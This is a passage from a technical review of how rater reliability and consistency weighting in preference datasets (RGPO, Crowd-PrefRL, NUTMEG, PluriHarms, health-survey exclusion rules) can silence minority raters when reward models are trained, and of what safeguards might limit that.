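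| Dataset and model | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, with RGPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | 50.8% | 52.0% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 28.8% | 31.8% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | 44.3% | 46.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Across both datasets and all three training methods, RGPO improved 32 of 36 results, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. Ten of the 15 were for SimPO, which did very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO. For example, Llama won 31.6 percent of its uncorrected AlpacaEval comparisons before any of this training, 12.3 percent after training with SimPO alone, and only 25.6 percent with RGPO added.

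Most of the improvement seems to come from the first stage. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, the first stage alone raised the Arena-Hard result from 43.7 to 45.4 percent, while the second stage alone lowered it to 42.5 percent. However, besides reweighting the raters, the first stage classifies many more pairs as ties and drops them. Compared with equal weights, RGPO raised the share of ties from 12.3 to 29.0 percent in MultiPref and from 11.7 to 31.9 percent in HelpSteer2, which shrank the training sets by 19 and 23 percent.

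Huang and co-authors interpret the extra ties as ambiguous pairs that would have confused the model. Some probably are, but others may reflect firm differences in taste among raters. The tests can't detect the loss of those pairs because they measure how often one AI judge prefers the model's answers.

The researchers checked whether simply dropping doubtful pairs would work as well. When they removed the MultiPref pairs that raters had said they were least confident about, the Arena-Hard result rose to 45.2 percent, an increase about half as large as RGPO's. The AlpacaEval result rose by only half a point. For a closer comparison, they could have dropped as many pairs as RGPO did, choosing those with the most evenly split votes, without estimating any rater's reliability.

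### Gains without knowing who the raters were

The results on HelpSteer2 are the best reason to doubt that RGPO works by identifying reliable raters. The dataset does not record which rater gave which label, so Huang and co-authors used each label's position in the list, treating all the first labels as one rater's, all the second labels as another's, and so on up to six.

If different people fill the same position for different pairs, the reliability of "rater 3" is not any one person's reliability. Yet the gains on HelpSteer2 were at least as large as on MultiPref, where the researchers knew who had given each label. For DPO, RGPO raised the two AlpacaEval results by 3.0 and 2.1 points on HelpSteer2, compared with 2.7 and 1.1 on MultiPref.

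The researchers take this as evidence that RGPO can work without rater identities. They note that the positions differed systematically. For example, raters in the first three positions gave higher scores on average, and those in the fourth and fifth saw larger differences between the two answers. This may be because the project added later raters mainly when the earlier ones disagreed, in which case a rater's position would indicate something about the pair but very little about the rater.

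Much of RGPO's gain seems more likely to come from dropping or downweighting contested pairs, which does not require knowing who the raters are. Researchers could test this on MultiPref by shuffling the rater identities among the labels for each pair and running RGPO again. If the gain remained, rater reliability could not be its main cause.

### Using a negative weight to find a minority

A negative weight counts a dissenter's vote for the answer the dissenter rejected. If 11 of 15 raters prefer one answer and 4 prefer the other, reversing the four turns an 11-to-4 vote into roughly 15 to 0. A reward model trained on the result would treat a preference shared by 73 percent of raters as nearly unanimous. Ignoring the four would have the same effect on the percentage, but with 11 votes instead of 15.

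The same weights can reveal that a minority exists. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, showed this with simulated raters and a one-legged robot. They calculated weights with the spectral meta-learner, a method that starts from how often each pair of raters agree. If raters' errors are independent and each vote is 1 or −1, the covariance between the votes of raters $i$ and $j$ is

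$$(2q_i-1)(2q_j-1)$$

The method finds the weights that best account for these covariances, and each rater's weight is roughly proportional to $2q-1$. In the earlier example, two majority raters have a covariance of 0.64, and a majority rater and the dissenter have a covariance of −0.64. The weights of a majority rater and the dissenter are in the ratio 0.8 to −0.8.

Eleven of the 15 simulated raters favored the robot running forward, and the other four favored it jumping high. After 25,000 steps of training, the robot could not yet do both well, so the two groups often disagreed about which behavior was better. The weights separated the groups at about zero. After 100,000 steps, the robot had learned to do both, the groups agreed about nearly every comparison, and the weights no longer separated them.

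Chhan and colleagues repeated this with 150 simulated raters, 40 of them in the minority. A clustering program given only the weights found two groups after 25,000 steps. The researchers then combined the labels separately within each group. Compared with the groups' true preferences, the combined labels had an error of about 1 percent for the minority and none for the majority.

A developer could use the method in the same way on chatbot answers, but only if the pairs include the differences that divide people. Raters who prefer short answers look like everyone else if the two answers in each pair are equally long. The method also requires every rater to label every pair, which happens in few preference datasets, and real people rarely divide into two groups as neatly as these simulated ones. Still, checking for negative weights takes almost no effort once a developer has calculated the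 weights, and it is much better than letting the software automatically reverse the labels of raters with negative weights.

### Spammers who agree with everyone

Developers often use agreement scores to remove spammers, people who give worthless labels to earn money quickly. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers. The DICES-350 dataset had 123 raters, 19 of them spammers, who each judged 350 items for harmful language. The other had 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers, who answered 16 questions about their work.

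Fleisig and colleagues compared three scores: each person's average agreement with the others, measured by Cohen's kappa; CrowdTruth, the agreement-based score that Dutta and colleagues used for comparison; and MACE, a relative of Dawid and Skene's method. MACE assumes that on each item a person either gives the true answer or falls back on a personal habit, such as always saying "no", and it estimates how often the person does each. For each score, the researchers removed the lowest-ranked people a few at a time and counted how many people they had classified correctly.

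Most people are not spammers, so keeping everyone classifies 85 percent of people correctly in DICES-350 and 81 percent in the survey. No score beat that in the survey. In DICES-350, kappa and MACE beat it slightly, and did best when the researchers removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 percent of people. Removing more people generally reduced the variety of opinions and eventually moved the average answers away from those of the sincere participants. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5 percent.

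The scores failed because, contrary to expectations, most real spammers had answer patterns like everyone else's, and those who stood out were less random than sincere people and tended to repeat the same answer. If 70 percent of all answers are "no", someone who always says "no" agrees with another person 70 percent of the time. Two sincere people with independent views who each say "no" 70 percent of the time agree only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

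Tests with simulated spammers confirmed the problem. All three scores were good at detecting spammers who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed to detect them on both datasets. MACE detected them all in DICES-350 but failed on the survey.

These are only two datasets, and the labels for spammers may contain mistakes. Neither dataset uses pairwise preferences. In pairwise data, the closest equivalent to a spammer is a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading. If most people prefer longer answers, Dawid and Skene's method would score this rater among the best in the group. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as test questions with clear answers and records of how long people spend on the task.

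### Estimating a separate answer for each group

If different groups of people have different right answers, a model can estimate a separate answer for each group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE in this way. It compares a rater with others in her own group, so agreeing with them raises her score even if most raters in the dataset disagree with them.

NUTMEG was tested on simulated data with 150 raters, 20 percent of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the groups disagreed about more of the items, older methods recovered fewer of the minority's answers, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. Its estimates of how often each rater answered sincerely were also more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.81 with the true rates, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A developer who used MACE could therefore mistake good raters who disagree for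 bad ones.

NUTMEG needs more labels per item when the minority is a smaller share of the raters. When the minority made up 30 percent of raters, NUTMEG recovered 92 percent of the minority's answers from five labels per item. When it made up 10 percent, NUTMEG needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy. Both cases provide an average of about 1.5 minority labels per item, so accuracy seems to depend on the number of minority labels rather than the total. A developer could save money by deliberately assigning minority raters to each item instead of collecting more labels at random.

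Even if 15 randomly chosen raters labeled each item, about 21 percent of items would have no label from a group that makes up 10 percent of raters (0.9¹⁵). NUTMEG can fill such gaps with the group's answers to items on which the other groups gave similar answers. This is risky, and Ivey and colleagues turned it off when they trained models on real data.

For that test, they used ratings of politeness and offensiveness from people who had given their age, gender, race and education. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on other combined labels or on the raw ratings. For offensiveness, the models did not differ significantly. The researchers think people's views of what is offensive varied for reasons unrelated to these groups.

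Preferences about chatbot answers may often have the same problem. A preference for short answers probably doesn't follow age or gender closely, but NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group shares one answer to each item, so it would treat a rater who disagrees with her own group much as MACE treats a rater who disagrees with the majority.

A developer could instead group raters by their choices, for example with the weights from *Crowd-PrefRL*. But people who use the same shortcut also make similar choices, so the developer would need planted errors to check that a group shares a point of view rather than a shortcut.

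*Dealing with Disagreements* trains a model with a separate output for each rater, so it doesn't need to group them. On seven tasks involving hate speech and emotions, this worked at least as well as training on majority labels, while preserving each rater's pattern of judgments. But it needs many labels from each rater. In the hate speech dataset, 18 raters gave about 4,800 labels each on average, compared with about 20 each in Chen and colleagues' study of reading difficulty.

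### How developers have screened raters

Developers can also use agreement to decide who becomes a rater. In 2020, Stiennon and co-authors at OpenAI trained a model to summarize text and found that raters agreed with them 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

In 2022 Ouyang and co-authors, also at OpenAI, hired about 40 raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Candidates ranked answers and flagged sensitive texts, and the researchers compared the results with their own. They aimed for at least 75 percent agreement on both tasks, and also considered how well candidates wrote answers to sensitive requests.

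A careful candidate whose tastes differ from the researchers' could easily fail a screening test based on agreement with them. Suppose she and a researcher each follow their own tastes 90 percent of the time. If their tastes match, they will agree on 82 percent of pairs. If their tastes are opposite on half of the pairs, they will agree on only 50 percent of all pairs. If she failed the test, she would never label anything, and no later weighting could restore her influence. Testing whether candidates catch planted errors would be fairer to her.

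It is unclear how much the InstructGPT test narrowed the range of opinion. The selected raters agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a separate group from the same suppliers who had not taken the test. These figures suggest that the test did not make the raters unusually alike, but do not show which candidates it turned away.

Recent public datasets rarely contain enough information to check whether dissenters were lost. HelpSteer2 includes several labels for each pair but not who gave them, and Chhan and colleagues found that other preference datasets typically lack either rater identities or multiple labels for the same pair. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study of spammers. Only two were still available with both multiple answers to each question and the answers of people the original researchers had classified as spammers.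 To make the check possible, a developer would have to publish the removed labels too, with an anonymous ID for each rater and the reason each was removed.

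## Whose views lose influence when inconsistent raters count for less

Raters who disagree with the majority keep their influence under consistency weighting if their judgments are consistent. But a minority whose members find most of the comparisons close can lose nearly all of its influence, even if they read everything carefully. People are least consistent about differences they care little about, so who loses influence depends on which comparisons the developer collects.

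### A careful minority with close calls

Suppose 100 raters all read carefully and choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Eighty care about tone and, on a typical pair, see a score gap of 2 in favor of the friendlier answer. The other 20 care mainly about whether advice is affordable. The two answers hardly differ in affordability, so these raters see a gap of only 0.5, in favor of the plainer answer.

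A majority rater picks the friendlier answer 88 percent of the time, and a minority rater picks the plainer one 62 percent of the time. Their repeat-agreement rates are

$$0.88^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 0.79 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.62^2 + 0.38^2 \approx 0.53$$

With the weight $2r-1$, each majority rater counts for 0.58 and each minority rater for 0.06. The minority's share of the total weight falls from 20 percent to

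$$\frac{20 \times 0.06}{20 \times 0.06 + 80 \times 0.58} \approx 2.5\%$$

The other weighting rules also reduce the minority's share, some of them much less.

| Rule | Minority's share of the weight |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20% |
| $r$ | 14.4% |
| $2q-1$ | 7.4% |
| Log-odds | 5.9% |
| $2r-1$ | 2.5% |
| Exclude below 0.75 | 0% |

With equal weights, 78 percent of the labels favor the friendlier answer, and a reward model would learn a gap of 1.27. Weights of $2r-1$ would raise the gap to 1.88, almost what it would be without the minority's labels.

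Even with equal weights, a weak preference has less influence on training because the rater's votes partly cancel out. Out of 100 labels, a minority rater gives about 62 to the plainer answer and 38 to the friendlier one, a net 24 votes, while a majority rater gives her side a net 76. The minority supplies 7.4 percent of the net votes under equal weights and 0.8 percent under weights of $2r-1$. When votes express preferences, weighting by consistency therefore discounts a weak preference a second time. Discounting inconsistent votes makes sense when each vote is a guess at a right answer, as the log-odds derivation assumes.

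The minority also loses influence on the questions it cares about. Suppose cost is the issue in one pair in ten, and the gaps are reversed on those pairs, so that the minority sees a gap of 2 in favor of the cheaper plan and the majority sees a gap of 0.5 in favor of the more expensive one. Over all pairs, the majority's repeat-agreement rate is now 0.76 and the minority's is 0.56, which leaves the minority with 5 percent of the weight. On the cost pairs, support for the cheaper plan drops from 48 percent of the labels to 40 percent after weighting.

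Separate weights for each kind of request would solve this problem, but they would give the most influence on each kind to the people who feel most strongly about it. On the cost pairs, the 20 minority raters would hold 71 percent of the weight, and the other 80 would share the rest. Some developers may think this is fair, but they should choose it openly rather than through a quality score.

Checking for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, instead of repeating pairs doesn't help. Raters also produce more cycles when the options are close in quality, and the students in May's study produced cycles by weighing several qualities at once.

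### Permissive raters in a dataset of harm scores

In *PluriHarms*, the raters with the worst consistency scores tended to hold one kind of opinion. To build the dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. They kept 150 versions, most of them borderline, and all 100 raters scored each one from 0 to 100.

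With no exact repeats to go by, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, and a request counted toward a theme only if all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five requests, the inconsistency ratio is

$$\frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of her scores drawn at random}}$$

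A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across a few randomly chosen requests. Ghafouri and colleagues treat lower ratios as evidence of more valid preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge requests more permissively. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency ratio and her average harm score was −0.65, and the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. On this evidence, a developer who gave inconsistent raters less weight would train a stricter chatbot without deciding to.

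However, a rater can get a high ratio just by being permissive. Two raters might each have a fixed cutoff, give 100 to every request above it and 0 to every request below it, and repeat every score if asked again. The strict one gives 100 to half of all requests and to 90 percent of those about weapons. The permissive one gives 100 to 20 percent of all requests and to half of those about weapons. On a scale where 100 counts as 1, the strict rater's variance is 0.09 within the weapons theme and 0.25 overall, a ratio of 0.36. The permissive rater's variance is 0.25 within the theme and 0.16 overall, a ratio of 1.56. The permissive rater looks more than four times as inconsistent, although both apply their cutoffs perfectly.

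This happens because the scale has ends and the theme mixes mild requests with severe ones. If a strict rater could add 13 points to every score, her variances and her ratio would stay the same. In practice, her scores on severe themes run into the top of the scale. The average score for a request about how to win the trust of children under 12 online was already 86. Dividing by the rater's overall variance corrects for compression that affects all her scores equally, but not for compression that affects some themes more than others.

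In a mild theme, the bias is reversed. If the strict rater gives a score of 100 to 30 percent of the requests and the permissive rater gives it to 5 percent, their ratios are 0.84 and 0.30. The overall correlation therefore depends on whether the themes are more severe than the dataset as a whole. They probably are, because the language models chose from a list of harm themes and could assign no theme to a harmless request. Carelessness may add to the effect. Someone who scores at random has a ratio near 1 and an average near 50, and so looks permissive if attentive raters average above 50.

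The correlation of −0.65 is therefore weak evidence that permissive people are less sure of their views. Calculating it separately for mild and severe themes would show how much of it comes from the scale, and having the raters score some requests again would avoid the problem. But a developer who used this ratio as a weight would reduce the influence of permissive raters whatever the cause of the correlation.

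Removing the inconsistent half of the raters would move the overall average score by about 6.6 points, not the more than 13 that Ghafouri and colleagues report. Their figure is the difference between the average scores of the two halves, and dropping one half moves the overall average by about half that difference.

The 18.6 percent figure for reversed majority verdicts is too high as well. According to the researchers' appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3 percent) changed when they used only the more consistent raters, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent ones. The higher figure seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 percent, but a developer would apply only one of these filters.

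Some verdicts would change even if a developer dropped half of the raters at random. If the share of raters who call a request harmful is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, dropping a random half would reverse about 6 of the 150 verdicts. Consistency filtering reversed 17, so it apparently has an effect beyond chance, but perhaps a third of those reversals could be due to chance.

The permissive raters do not form an obvious demographic group. In Li and colleagues' analysis, men, liberals and more educated people gave somewhat lower harm scores, and people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ones. These and other traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in scores, though most of that variation came from differences between requests, which raters' traits could not have explained.

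Ghafouri and colleagues found no trait that predicted the inconsistency ratio itself to a statistically significant degree among 97 raters. Sex came closest, with women's ratios 0.044 higher on average. Their claim that these results rule out moderate or large differences is too strong. For Black raters, the estimated difference was 0.031 with a standard error of 0.039, so the true difference could be as large as 0.11, which is more than the standard deviation of raters' ratios (about 0.09). A developer who checked the weights by race, sex and age might find nothing wrong and still have made the chatbot stricter.

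### Who scores lower in other fields

Economists have measured consistency in much larger samples. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) had 1,182 Dutch adults divide points between two accounts 25 times, with a different exchange rate each time. One account, picked at random, would pay out. Two choices contradict each other if someone picks division A when B was available, then picks B when A would have cost less. The consistency score is the fraction of the budgets left after shrinking them just enough to remove all such contradictions. It averaged 0.881, meaning a cut of about 12 percent.

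Scores were 5.1 points lower for older people than for younger ones, 3.3 points lower for people with low incomes, 2.6 points lower for people with less education and 2.4 points lower for women. In the published version, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) report that a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. This held among people with similar incomes and education, which supports the view that the score partly measures skill at making decisions. Weighting raters by such a score would therefore also shift influence toward wealthier households.

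If weights were proportional to scores, these gaps would matter little. Someone who scores 0.85 would have about 6 percent less influence than someone who scores 0.90. A cutoff can make the same gap matter much more. The wealth results imply that scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13. If the scores followed a bell curve, a cutoff that removed a fifth of the younger people would remove about a third of the older ones.

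Health researchers have argued for two decades about such cutoffs in surveys that ask the public to choose between treatments or to say how bad different illnesses would be. Health services use the answers to decide what to pay for. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, warned against removing people who fail rationality tests because doing so can discard valid preferences, bias the sample and make the results less precise.

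Many researchers continued to exclude respondents. Engel, Bansback and colleagues (2016), in *Exclusion Criteria in National Health State Valuation Studies*, reviewed 76 analyses that had excluded between 0 and 65 percent of respondents. Those excluded were more likely to be older, less educated and less healthy. Excluding less healthy people is especially unfortunate in a study of how bad it is to be ill, because they have some experience of illness.

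The number of people a study excludes depends partly on how carefully its participants worked. *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, which produced the values for England, excluded 84 of 996 participants. Most of the 84 had rated the worst possible health no lower than the mildest problem, and the others had given every state the same value. *Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology* (2022) excluded 1,159 of 1,684. Those exclusions were easier to defend because participants had spent five seconds or less on 21 percent of the valuations.

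Interviewers can also cause inconsistency. Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017), in *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, studied 1,296 people in five Chinese cities, 44 percent of whom rated a worse state of health above a better one at least once. Relative to no inconsistency, severe inconsistency was about twice as likely among men as among women, and about seven times as likely with one particular interviewer as with a typical one. It became less common as interviewers gained practice. Age and education made no significant difference, unlike in some earlier studies. Giving inconsistent respondents less weight would have reduced their influence because of their interviewers' poor explanations, and the same could happen to preference raters who are given bad instructions.

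Attention checks in surveys measure whether people read the question, which is slightly different from whether their judgments are consistent. In *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, Rettig and Blom (2024) hid an instruction to click on a logo in the text before a question about Germany leaving the European Union. Attention depended closely on text length, and also differed by age, sex, education and device. They conclude that removing inattentive people would probably bias the sample and that researchers should shorten the questions instead.

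The groups that do worse are not the same from one test to the next.

| Source | Test | Who did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Contradictions in money choices | Older people, women, and people with low income or education |
| Engel and colleagues | Exclusion rules in health valuations | Older, less educated and less healthy people |
| Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues | Illogical health values | Men |
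| Studies that Rettig and Blom reviewed | Attention checks | Often younger, male or less educated people, but many studies found no difference |

Low education is the trait most often linked to inconsistent judgments. Older people tend to do worse on consistency tests and better on attention tests, so a developer's choice of test could give more influence to either older or younger raters. None of these tests used chatbot answers, so a developer would have to check which raters lose influence in each project.

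There is little evidence that working in a second language makes raters less consistent, though it seems an obvious cause. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) expected people's judgments of hate speech to be less stable when the language switched between English and German than when it stayed the same, but they did not find this. They tested only one task, and long chatbot answers may be harder to follow in a second language than short posts.

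### The argument over equal weights

The best argument for weighting is that a non-attitude is not a minority value, so someone who has no opinion and clicks at random loses nothing when her label counts for less. Ghafouri and colleagues add that methods for representing diverse preferences cannot work properly if they treat such labels as diversity. For example, a system that tailors answers to individuals would attribute tastes to a person who doesn't have them.

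Random labels also dilute the views of people who have opinions. Suppose 40 raters firmly prefer answer A, 20 firmly prefer B, and 40 choose at random. With equal weights, the minority that prefers B holds 20 percent of the influence. Removing the random raters raises that to 33 percent, but B's share of the labels falls from 40 to 33 percent because the random labels were split evenly between A and B. Random labels pull every comparison toward an even split, which makes a minority's view harder to detect but doesn't reduce its share of the labels.

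Non-attitudes distort the result more when people without an opinion all follow the same cue. If those 40 raters always chose the longer answer, and B were longer than A, B would win by 60 to 40 even though people with a view prefer A by two to one. Weights based on repeated questions would not reduce the 40 raters' influence, because they would give the same answer each time.

One can argue against giving inconsistent raters less weight on the grounds that everyone's views should count equally. Voters who change their minds every week still have one vote each. Some health researchers have argued for keeping inconsistent respondents on similar grounds. *Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision‐Making* (2025), a Swiss survey of 4,745 people about primary care, found that 26 percent failed its consistency test, and that failure was associated with low education and poor health literacy. The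 researchers kept everyone because the results were meant to inform policy for the whole population. Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues make the same argument about surveys that set national health values. They say researchers cannot exclude the kinds of people who tend to be inconsistent, so interviewers should take more care with them.

Raters, as workers, have no right to influence a product, but the users they stand for have a stronger claim. If a fifth of users find tone unimportant, a reward model that reflects only the other four fifths is wrong about users as a whole. This argument is weaker when the raters were never a fair sample of users, because even equal weights would preserve the sample's imbalance. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) note in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a platform where many researchers find raters, are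 whiter and younger than the US population.

Giving raters equal standing is a reason not to discard the labels of someone who tried to answer but could not settle on an answer. It doesn't require a developer to train on random guesses. A person who guessed because she was tired hasn't expressed a view, and the respectful thing to do is ask her again when she has rested.

A rater who gives inconsistent judgments may be reporting a real conflict. One rater in PRISM twice scored a chatbot's noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the reply could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive. If she had been choosing between that reply and a blunt one, her two labels might have canceled out, and a reward model would have learned, correctly for her, that the answers are about equally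 good. Removing raters like her makes the model predict stronger preferences on contested questions than the public holds.

Knowing more about a post can also make it harder to label. *Dealing with Disagreements* describes interviews in which raters from the communities discussed in gang-related posts drew on their own experience and labeled the posts differently from graduate students. A rater who knows that the same line could be a threat or a song lyric might well hesitate where an outsider would not.

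Both sides could accept that non-attitudes should count for less and that real conflicts should not, but repeat-agreement is low in both cases. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their routine protocol cannot distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people form on the spot, and they report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who had passed attention checks. This favors equal weights, on questions of value, for all raters who have shown that they read the answers. The case for weighting by consistency is much stronger on questions of fact, where wavering usually means that the rater doesn't know.

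### Safeguards and their costs

Scoring raters on planted errors instead of repeats would protect the minority. In the example of tone and cost, suppose all 100 raters see a gap of 4 when one answer contains such an error. They would all reject the error 98 percent of the time, so they would get equal weights and the minority would keep its 20 percent of the total weight. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues recommend clear-cut control items as a way to check quality without throwing away disagreement. The developer has to pay for labels of little training value and make sure the items are clear to people unlike the developer, for instance by first trying them out on raters from several backgrounds.

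If the developer still wants consistency weights, fixing each group's total weight puts a floor under its influence. For rater $i$ in group $g$, the adjusted weight is

$$w_i' = w_i \times \frac{S_g}{\sum_{j \in g} w_j}$$

where $S_g$ is the share of the total that the group should have. This could be its share of the raters or, better, its share of the expected users. In the example, $S_g$ = 0.2 would give the minority back its full 20 percent.

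The adjustment protects the group's total influence, but some members may still have little. Suppose 15 of the 20 minority raters waver as before, with weights of 0.06, while the other 5 have firm views and weights of 0.58. Those 5 would hold 76 percent of the group's influence, so the group's average would be about as noisy as one from 8 equally weighted raters. If members of a group really are guessing, a fixed total also guarantees that their guesses keep affecting the model.

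The developer must also know who belongs to which group. It may have records of raters' age or education, but not of whether they care about cost, and fixing totals by age or race would have done little for the permissive raters in PluriHarms. Sorting raters by their choices, as in *Crowd-PrefRL*, works poorly for a group whose members choose inconsistently, because their choices look nearly random. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues warn that asking for more personal details can threaten privacy and put an undue burden on minority groups, particularly if the resulting product does not serve them any better.

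Comparing results with and without the weights takes less work. The developer can start by adding up the weights of each known group and comparing its share of the total weight with its share of the raters, which takes minutes. An overall measure of lost data would miss the problem. In the example, the labels from the 100 weighted raters are worth as much as those of 84 equally weighted raters, by the usual formula $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, even though the minority has lost almost all its influence.

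The developer should also compare the opinions of raters with high and low weights, such as how often each group prefers the longer answer or a refusal. PluriHarms found the link with permissiveness this way, and the comparison needs no personal data. A difference shows which kind of answer the weights will lead the chatbot to favor, but it does not prove that the weights are unfair, since careless raters may also favor one kind of answer.

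The next step is to train the three reward models described earlier, with consistency weights, equal weights and shuffled weights, and list the pairs on which they disagree. This takes three times the compute of training one reward model but requires no extra labels.

In health research, such comparisons have often found little difference. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications* (2012), an Australian survey with 161 responses, 77 percent of people repeated an earlier choice. Leaving out the others did not change the relative importance of the factors that influenced people's choices, and the researchers kept everyone. The Swiss survey also reached much the same conclusions with and without the people who failed. But these results are averages over whole samples, and an average can stay the same even when a small group's preferences are removed from it.

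*Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease* (2023) compared seven exclusion rules because researchers do not agree on what counts as inconsistent. The health states kept the same logical order under every rule, but their values changed. The values were highest when the researchers excluded people who had not rated pain as the least severe state, and lowest when they excluded everyone who had failed any of three checks, including the pain check. If two reasonable rules shift the results in opposite directions, a developer should publish both sets of results or explain the choice between them.

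Finally, the developer can ask wavering raters for their reasons. It would show a rater a pair that she had judged both ways, tell her so, and ask whether one choice was a slip, she had no opinion, or she saw merit in both answers. This could clear raters who unfairly failed a test, as thinking aloud did for some participants in the study by Ryan and colleagues. Asking 100 raters about five pairs each, at two minutes a pair, would take about 17 hours of their time, plus time for someone to read the answers.

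People can make up reasons for choices they made without thinking, especially if they suspect that their pay depends on their answers. It would help to promise that no answer will reduce their pay, and to ask some consistent raters the same questions so that being asked doesn't seem like an accusation. The consistent raters' reasons can also show that their high weights are a mistake, for example if several of them say they always choose the longer answer.
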